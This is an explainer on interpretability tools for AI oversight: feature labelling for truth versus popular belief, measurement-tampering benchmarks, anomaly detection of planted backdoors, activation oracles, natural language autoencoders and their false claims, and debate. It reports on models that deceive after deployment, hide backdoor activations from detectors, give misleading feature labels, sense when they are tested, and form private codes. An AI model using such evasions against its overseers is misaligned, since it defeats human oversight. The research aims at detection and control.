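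An overseer using SHIFT to choose between two classifiers would pick the one with fewer suspicious features. For ELK, Marks expects that finding the influential features would go mostly fine, but that labelling them would "completely fail". If $C_b$ relies on features for "true according to smart humans", the overseer has to tell those from features for "true", which is probably as hard as telling the classifiers apart. The overseer would label each feature using its inputs and outputs, the same kind of evidence that was not enough to distinguish the classifiers.

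Marks does not think this reasoning is airtight, because labels did expose the gender features in the SHIFT experiment.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two features, $T$ and $H$, each with a value of 0 or 1. $T$ is 1 when the model's own best guess is that a statement is true, and $H$ is 1 when the model expects well-informed people to believe it. The model answers "true" whenever $T + 2H$ is greater than 0.5.

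| Statement | $T$ | $H$ | Trusted answer | Unedited model | $H$ ablated | $T$ ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | True | True | True | True |
| 17 × 3 = 52 | 0 | 0 | False | False | False | False |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice | 0 | 0 | False | False | False | False |
| No input makes this program delete the user's files | 0 | 1 | None | True | False | True |
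| This compound will cure the disease | 1 | 0 | None | True | True | False |

In the fourth row, reviewers have searched the program and found no dangerous input, but the model has identified one. In the fifth, experts expect the compound to fail, but the model predicts it will work. Only statements that people are wrong about, like these, can distinguish the two features, and nobody has a trusted answer for them. Popular myths such as the one about lightning don't help, because well-informed people already know they are false.

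An explainer given only the first three rows would label both features "true statements", and both labels would get perfect scores. Adding the fourth row could make the label score better on $H$, the wrong feature, than on $T$. A scorer no better informed than the reviewers would judge the statement about the program to be true, and so predict that a feature labelled "true statements" fires on it, but only $H$ does.

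Suppose the overseer wants the model to stop telling people what they want to hear. If they ablate $H$, the model reports its own best guess in every row. If they ablate $T$ by mistake, it repeats what people believe in every row. The mistaken edit is worse than no edit, because the unedited model at least contradicts the experts about the compound. But all three versions give the same answers in the first three rows, so the overseer would see no loss of accuracy there and might well count the edit as a success.

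In the relaxed version, the overseer can see that $T$ and $H$ differ in the last two rows, so they know which rows to investigate, though not yet which feature to trust. They could ask the model for an input that makes the program delete files, then run the program on it. If the files disappear, the overseer has a trusted answer for the fourth row and good evidence about which feature tracks truth. A debate between two models might also bring out such evidence. But many important questions have no such easy test, and a real model may have dozens of features that fire on true statements.

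Other questions become checkable with time. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle confirmed it by telescope in September 1846. An overseer could record both features on open questions now and compare them with the answers when they arrive. This might separate $T$ from $H$, but not from a third feature that tracks what people will believe once they have checked. That feature would match $T$ on every question that people eventually settle correctly, and could differ on the rest.

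### Reading a feature by its role

Marks prefers to label a feature by what it does in a circuit, a group of connected features that together produce some behaviour. A feature for what people believe should depend on what the model represents about those people, such as the evidence they have seen, while a feature for truth should depend more on the subject itself. A commenter on the post said it would be a warning sign if a classifier used a feature for how smart the questioner is to decide which answer to give, and not just how to phrase it.

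This would work best if the two circuits were separate, but they probably overlap. People are right about most things, so an efficient way to predict what an expert believes is to start from the truth and adjust for what the expert would miss. A language model also learns much of what it knows about the world from what people wrote, so what experts believe is evidence for what is true. $T$ and $H$ may therefore feed into each other. Each feature further back in the circuit also needs its own label, and accounts based on a model's weights cover only the direct connections.

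Marks and colleagues have automatically catalogued thousands of circuits. Marks calls that part of the work slapdash, because some of the behaviours don't seem real and there is no good way to measure the quality of the results. Marks also considers it an open question whether such a catalogue helps anyone understand a feature at all.

A feature may also do something narrower than its role suggests. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant doubts that a well-known "French neuron" detects French. It might do something nobody can explain that happens only in French text. Similarly, a feature that is in the right place in a circuit and fires on true statements might represent a more specific property that true statements usually have.

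Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals has to rest at least partly on behaviour. Alarming internal reasoning is convincing if it also predicts what the model does. For $T$ and $H$, overseers would have to confirm their reading of the circuit by checking the model's answers about the program and the compound, but nobody can yet tell whether those answers are correct.

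### Cases where the bad mechanism gives itself away

An overseer might do better to choose problems where the bad mechanism has to use a concept that people would recognise. Marks's example is measurement tampering, in which an AI system interferes with measurements so that it appears to have achieved an outcome. In the vault, $C_b$ answers "Does the diamond appear on camera?", so it must always represent the cameras. $C_g$ answers "Is the diamond there?", which Marks thinks need not involve the cameras. The overseer then only has to recognise a feature for cameras. Marks considers a solution to this narrower problem almost as useful as a solution to ELK.

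*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing how well researchers can tell whether measurements match the truth. Each has a trusted part, where the measurements always match, and a harder untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. A detector may learn from the measurements in both parts, but not from the correct answers in the untrusted part. This is a relaxed version of the problem because some of the measurements are known to be correct. In the untrusted training data for the diamond task, 40% of the examples are real successes and 10% are fake ones, so a fifth of the apparent successes are fake.

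| Dataset | Example of a fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock, and overwrites the checks for shine and for the word "Diamond" | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI system misses its profit target and forges the bank's website | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
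| Text properties | A text has the expected properties, but for a different reason | The best technique beat the baselines but was well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first one, and passes tests on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | The baselines did better than most of the new techniques, and all did poorly |

The measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen real success a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The ceiling is the score of a classifier trained on the correct answers. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the best techniques came to that ceiling on the diamond task, but they clearly fell far short of it on the other three tasks.

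One technique looks for signs of failed tampering, such as a hardness check that reports a diamond when the shine check does not. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also detect cases where the tampering succeeded. It was the best technique on the stories. Probes trained only on trusted examples did worse than chance there, because a cue that worked on the simple stories indicated the opposite on the harder ones.

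None of these techniques used labelled features, so the results show how hard the task is but do not test Marks's idea directly. Marks considered the benchmark a good test for the whole field. If researchers can't use interpretability tools to tell whether a classifier's answer depended on the concept of cameras, the tools are unlikely to help with anything subtler.

Even if the idea works, it covers only some cases. A good classifier may also represent the cameras, for instance because a thief has to avoid them. An unfamiliar way of tampering might involve no concept that the overseer would recognise. In the general case of truth and belief, there may be no giveaway, since a helpful model has to represent what its users believe to explain things to them. Marks also suggests that an overseer who notices a model attending to one camera in an odd way could check that camera closely, and might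 find the hack without having to settle what the feature means.

### Flagging outputs produced for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require labels. It tests whether a model produced an output in the usual way, and flags the output if not. In ARC's version, researchers start with examples where the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. They look for an explanation of how the model's weights lead it to predict that the diamond will appear. When the model makes the same prediction in a new case, they check whether that explanation still applies.

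Suppose the explanation is that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, so the light it reflects looks the same from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation no longer applies, so the detector should flag the case even if nobody had thought of that trick. The detector looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, since an input can be unusual without the model processing it unusually, and vice versa.

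ARC hopes the same method could catch a model that answers honestly in training in order to survive, then lies once it is deployed. But ARC has no adequate definition of an explanation and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will be able to find the explanations it needs. These explanations would have to exist in a form that a computer could use, though people would not have to understand them. Finding them is hard even for tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* shares networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenges for anyone who hopes to understand models completely.

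Experiments so far use substitutes that take less work than an explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors for four of the tasks.

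| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks, and detection was generally worse on Llama, the more capable model. Only two models were tested, so this may not be a trend. The population task was also flawed, because the correct answers to the easy Alice questions were all "true" and those to the hard ones were all "false".

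One detector counted the SAE features that fired on a test question but had never fired on the trusted questions. Its average AUROC on Llama was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for a standard measure of how far an activation lies from those on the trusted questions. The two detectors' results correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers, so breaking activations into features added almost nothing here.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results without looking at activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record how the loss on each example changes from copy to copy. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input $x$ is its average correlation with $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

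$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

Here $w$ ranges over the altered weights, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\hat{y}$ is the original model's answer to $x$, so nobody has to know the correct answer. A low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

They tested the method on language models with planted backdoors, which produce a hostile reply when a trigger appears in the prompt. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. When the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, the method scored 0.98 and the best activation-based detector scored 0.76. On a model trained to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active, the method had a perfect score and the best activation-based detector scored 0.91. This matters for feature labels because a model that can hide a mechanism from detectors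 that read activations might also hide it from an SAE.

A backdoor is probably easy to detect. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to use parts of the weights that barely affect normal performance, and this distinguishes it in their test. A natural flaw might share most of its mechanism with normal behaviour. ARC suggests more natural tests, including one close to the problem of truth and belief. A character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model thinks the character doesn't. A good detector should distinguish these two cases.

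A flag is also less useful to an overseer than a label. It doesn't identify what is unusual, so it gives no direction to ablate. Unusual processing is also often harmless. For example, a model that solves a problem no person could solve may well use a mechanism that never appeared in the trusted examples. One of the thresholds Keenan and colleagues mention would also flag 5% of normal outputs.

The method also needs trusted examples in which both the model's output and its mechanism are sound. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor's trigger, so a few bad examples are tolerable. With features for truth and belief, every trusted example could be bad. ARC's version avoids this problem in the vault because it explains the predicted footage, and the diamond really was there in the trusted examples. But a model that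 answers questions may have relied on $H$ for every trusted answer. Relying on $H$ would then be its normal mechanism, and even a perfect detector would not flag its answer about the program.

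## Can a model be trained to describe its own activations truthfully?

Most of the explainers described so far work from outside the model. They read the text on which a feature fires, so they would probably give the same label to a feature for truth and a feature for popular belief. If the model uses these two features differently, its later layers must respond to the difference. A copy of the model has the same layers and might learn to put that difference into words. The copy would also be about as capable as the model it describes, and no outside explainer can match that when the model is the best one available.

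Training a model to describe its own activations truthfully is difficult because nobody can supply true descriptions for most of them. Researchers therefore have to reward something else and hope that this also makes the descriptions true.

### Do models explain themselves better than outsiders do?

The privileged access hypothesis is the claim that a model can describe its own activations better than another model can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests it on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained several models to produce a feature's existing label from its direction alone, then tested them on features held out of training. They also tested the models on whole activations, which have no existing labels, so they scored each description by how well it predicted which text would produce activations in the same direction.

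| Explainer | Agreement with existing labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after matching its activations to the smaller model's | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The model explained itself better than a much larger model could explain it, but a close relative explained it equally well. Matching the larger model's activations to the first model's beforehand also closed most of the larger model's gap on features. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations and doesn't require special self-knowledge. An overseer who distrusts a model could have a trusted relative explain it instead, if the relative were capable enough.

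Trained models can also predict the results of some interventions on themselves. The researchers replaced part of Qwen3 8B's activations on one sentence with activations from another, then asked the model whether and how its answer would change. Qwen got the whole prediction right 5% of the time without training and 64% with it. A Llama model trained on the same task got 54% right.

Other evidence is less favourable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) than that of other models. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks, the describing model could have worked out everything in its descriptions of activations from the input text alone. A fair test therefore has to compare the describing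 model with one that is given only the input text.

Models trained to label features from their directions are called feature verbalisers. They take little compute to run because they don't need to search a large body of text for each feature. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained three sizes of Gemma 3 this way. About a quarter of the way through each model, with 12,000 training labels, agreement with existing labels on one test set rose from 15% for the smallest model to 49% for the largest. This trend is more hopeful than the one for GPT-2's neurons, which were harder to explain in larger models. But agreement in the largest model fell to 20% at the deepest layer tested. Meng and colleagues also note that agreement does not show that a label is correct. If a verbaliser's label correctly described something the existing label had missed, it would score lower.

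### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes oracles trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the point where the activations came from. The researchers knew each answer from the text.

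They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. For models that hinted at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. For a model that followed secret coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models with planted secrets, so what they learned generalized beyond their training tasks.

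Someone still has to think of a question to ask an oracle, and the question can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model believes its user is Russian may say yes because this sounds plausible. When Anthropic researchers built oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle explained an answer about bypassing electronic locks by discussing how memorable brand names are.

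### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that describes activations without needing questions about them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but represents an activation as a passage of English instead of a list of feature values.

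1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one token in a middle or late layer.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces an activation $R(z)$. This copy ends at the layer that $h$ came from.
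4. Training adjusts both copies to bring $R(z)$ closer to $h$. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

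Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start, in which they gave Claude Opus 4.5 many texts, each cut off at some token, and asked it to describe what a language model would be thinking about at that point. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training,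 a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

The loss does not require a description to be true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "gardening" for every activation about medicine and "medicine" for every activation about gardening. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it rebuilds both kinds of activation as well as it would from true descriptions, so the loss is the same.

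Training rewards the verbaliser for using different words when the features for truth and widespread belief have different values, since the reconstructor can then rebuild the activation more accurately. But the loss would be the same if the words "true" and "widely believed" were swapped throughout. Only the warm start and the penalty tie the words to their usual meanings. A model that saw the text but not the activations wrote the warm-start summaries, so the summaries can't establish which word belongs to which feature on questions that model gets wrong.

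A verbaliser is also a copy of a model that the overseer may not trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may report honestly even when the original model would not, because its training rewards it for conveying everything in the activation. They are less sure about information that a model cannot put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to name the trigger that activates it.

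### Discoveries that other evidence confirmed

The most convincing result concerns early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They examined five conversations, each with a reply in a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

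The researchers began to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which gave them a check that did not depend on the NLA. Nobody had needed to guess the cause before reading the descriptions. But anyone could already see that the reply was in the wrong language.

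An NLA also offers a way to make edits without a dictionary of features. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually completed the couplet with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote this description to be about a mouse, replacing "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house". If $z$ is the original description and $z'$ the rewritten one, the steering direction is

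$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$$

They added this direction to the activation at the end of the line. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", but the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the rewritten description had no effect on this model. The plan may have been spread over several tokens or mattered more in another layer.

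In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number while hidden instructions offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. This produced odd answers much more often than steering with a random direction. The result is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the edit did not simply make a word it contained more likely. But the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

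The auditing benchmark used the model with a secret objective from Anthropic's earlier auditing game. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the single cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. An SAE trained on the same kind of general text revealed features for individual habits but not the idea that connected them.

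The NLA helped only in some conditions. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents about the planted objective, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the habits but not their cause. Even under favourable conditions, more than 85% of the audits without training data failed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to check whether a model was aware of being tested when it did not say so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was aware on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in 16% of the tests for destructive behaviour while coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rose when they steered the model towards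 awareness of testing, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

Describing only a sample of tokens can miss a lot. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly wrote about it. Describing every token would take too much compute, because each description requires hundreds of tokens of output. An overseer therefore has to choose which tokens to describe, and may miss a brief harmful thought that occurs at other tokens.

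### How much of the text is false?

An NLA can help researchers find a real problem and still be wrong about most details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions of ordinary text, about 64% of claims about the general theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. False claims were usually related to the text's subject, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and looks for independent evidence before relying on them.

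The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though deleting true claims from a description left a worse reconstruction, on average, than deleting false ones. The difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

In other models it rose. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were contradicted by the source text or had no support in it. Yet another language model, given only the description, could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. The descriptions evidently contained a lot of information, though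 often in the form of false statements. (The count may be somewhat harsh, because the source text cannot confirm a true claim about what the model expects to come next.)

A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much the warm start matters. The researchers trained one NLA in the normal way. For another, they asked Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but false. After the main training, the two had almost the same FVE:

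| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA explained 68% of the variance, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible, which here means untrue of the text. Someone who saw only the fraction of variance explained would have had little reason to prefer the first NLA.

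The same researchers found that training does remove some kinds of falsehood. In another run, they ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser dropped it within 100 steps, probably because an unchanging sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor. False statements that vary with the activation can remain because they help the reconstructor.

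These experiments used one fairly old, small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup for that model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced far more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so the exact percentages may not apply to frontier models. The comparison also shows that a higher FVE does not necessarily mean more truthful descriptions.

A few true words may carry most of the information, which would partly explain why an NLA can do so well with false claims. Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when told to make everything else up. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67.

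Dingeto (2026) tested this more directly in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, taking descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA for the same Qwen model and changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The real share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be present. Simple probes of the activations also recovered a text's general subject much better than its specific facts. Many of the details the verbaliser invents may not be in the activation it is describing.

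### Can better training reduce the falsehoods?

Lek and colleagues found that the usual loss can fail to reward an informative description. If four equally likely activations point up, down, left and right, the description "horizontal" is informative because it rules out two of them. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't change and the description gets no extra reward.

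Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor tell which it is. The share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted fell from 84% with their ordinary NLAs to 72% with Flow-NLA for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, with little change in how much a reader could predict from the text. This is a real improvement, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new loss does not require descriptions to be true either.

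The two copies might also develop a private code. Dingeto found such codes in all five runs of standard training in a small artificial setting where every fact was known. The reconstructor relied on false words in the verbaliser's text, and most of this reliance disappeared when an independently trained reconstructor read the same text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But these tests would not expose a verbaliser that consistently wrote "gardening" for "medicine", because a faithful French translation would contain the same mistake.

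### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem goes beyond invented details. They consider a description which says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs, while the second half explains what the activation does. If the verbaliser had replaced the second half with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would have changed only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

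An overseer who ablates this state to make the model blunter relies on the second half, for which the FVE provides no direct evidence.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related distinction on one released NLA. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each candidate description, and the test measured which one was closer to the real activation. The NLA's own description gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the rival differed from the original in a single false claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", the original gave the closer match only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this may be no better than chance. A human reader would have to choose between the descriptions without seeing the real activation. The false claims could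 all be checked against the conversation, so the test does not cover claims about what the model was planning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree, but point out that the other means are missing where overseers most need them. Nobody has a record of whether a deployed model believed it was being tested, or whether it has a hidden goal. The three checks on awareness of testing show that the NLA responds to some difference between tests and ordinary use. But the checks would give the same results if the NLA were responding to a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked. Suppressing that state could have different effects from suppressing a belief about being tested.

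Steering does not fully settle the question. The reward experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "penalty" into a direction that changes the model's choices, but the model may respond to this direction much as it would to a new instruction in its prompt, whatever the original activation represented. Šekrst and Geld still recommend a version of the experiment as a routine test. The researcher rewrites the explanatory part of a description and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support that part. If it changes, the researcher steers with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares the result with what the explanation predicts.

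*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such descriptions help predict behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs than with the transcript alone.

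The tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the claims where the change altered the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly gave a cause for only 0.6%. The changes were to prompts, and the agent was not allowed to experiment on the model. But an overseer deciding whether to ablate something also needs to know what causes what, and it would be risky to assume that the descriptions give this information for activations when they do not for prompts.

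### Making some claims checkable

Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that a simple probe can read certain facts from its activations. During training, small predictors estimate these facts from the activations, and the model's weights change to make this easier. An overseer can then compare the verbaliser's claims about those facts with the output of an independently trained probe.

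Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. An adversary rewrote descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe still distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 (roughly chance) on a model without the special training. This supports using a separate check instead of the reconstruction score.

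The method covers only facts that someone chose beforehand and could label during training. An overseer could use it to make "this text concerns medicine" readable. For "this statement is true", they would again lack the answers needed to tell truth from popular belief, so the probe might make the same mistakes as the verbaliser and appear to confirm them.

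## Could debate between models settle which label is right?

An overseer who cannot check a label can ask another AI system to check it, but then needs a reason to trust that system. Adding a third system to check the second raises the same problem, so the chain of checks can only end at something a person can verify.

This is a practical worry. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025) describes experiments in which language models gave features misleading labels that still scored well.

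An honest checker can also be less reliable than its test results suggest. Researchers often evaluate an interpretability agent by whether it reproduces an explanation that people have already worked out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may pass by remembering the earlier analysis or relying on superficial cues, and that the human explanation may itself be incomplete. An agent that does very well on well-known features could therefore do much worse on the unexplained features that the overseer needs it for.

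One proposal for ending the chain is debate, in which two AI systems argue until their disagreement comes down to a point small enough for a person to settle.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and one model's gain is the other's loss. Neither model has to defend an answer it considers false, and both may give the same answer. To win, a model needs to expose only one flaw in the other's case.

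In their example, two models, Alice and Bob, debate where a user should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can now decide by looking up passport services, without comparing everything about Alaska and Bali.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting, but an example shows why it might hold in some. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers up to a million. Bob asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to her total, so at least one of them is also false. Bob picks a half with a false count and asks Alice to divide it again. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about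 a single number. The judge has only had to add pairs of counts and check whether that number is prime.

Irving and colleagues also give a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Let $H$ be the judge's decision, $q$ the question and $x_0, x_1, \dots$ the statements. Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

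Alice can make an opening statement and then answer whatever Bob replies, until the judge agrees with her. A judge working alone in a reasonable time can solve the problems in a class called P. With one statement from one model, the judge can solve those in NP, where answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. With a long enough debate, the same judge can solve everything in PSPACE, which includes problems that would take astronomically long to work through directly.

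The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The judge may need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made of $s$ simple steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, then that step's result and its two inputs, for a total of at most

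$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a computation of a million steps, this is about 23 bits.

A neural network is also a long computation made of simple steps, so a debate could settle any dispute about a feature's value on a given text. The overseer hardly needs a debate for this, because they can usually run the model and read off the value. It is harder to decide whether the text fits the label. Arithmetic can't determine whether a paragraph counts as flattery, so the judge has to decide.

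Irving and colleagues ran a small test of debate using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won for 88.9% of the images. The liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Without that rule, the honest player won for only 74.4%. The players also couldn't lie about the pixels, so all the evidence the judge saw was real.

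### Letting debaters look inside the model

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that each debater could see the other's activations from earlier turns. They thought this would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater might know that its opponent was lying and still have to convince the judge.

By 2020, alignment researchers had proposed giving debaters interpretability tools as well, so that a debater could win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive reasoning inside its opponent. Training debaters to do this is awkward because they would need to practise on deceptive models, which somebody would have to produce.

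Richard Ngo's 2022 list of research ideas, *some conceptual alignment research projects*, included debate about a model's weights. One commenter thought this could achieve more than existing interpretability tools, because a debater who was really trying to win would build whatever useful tools were missing.

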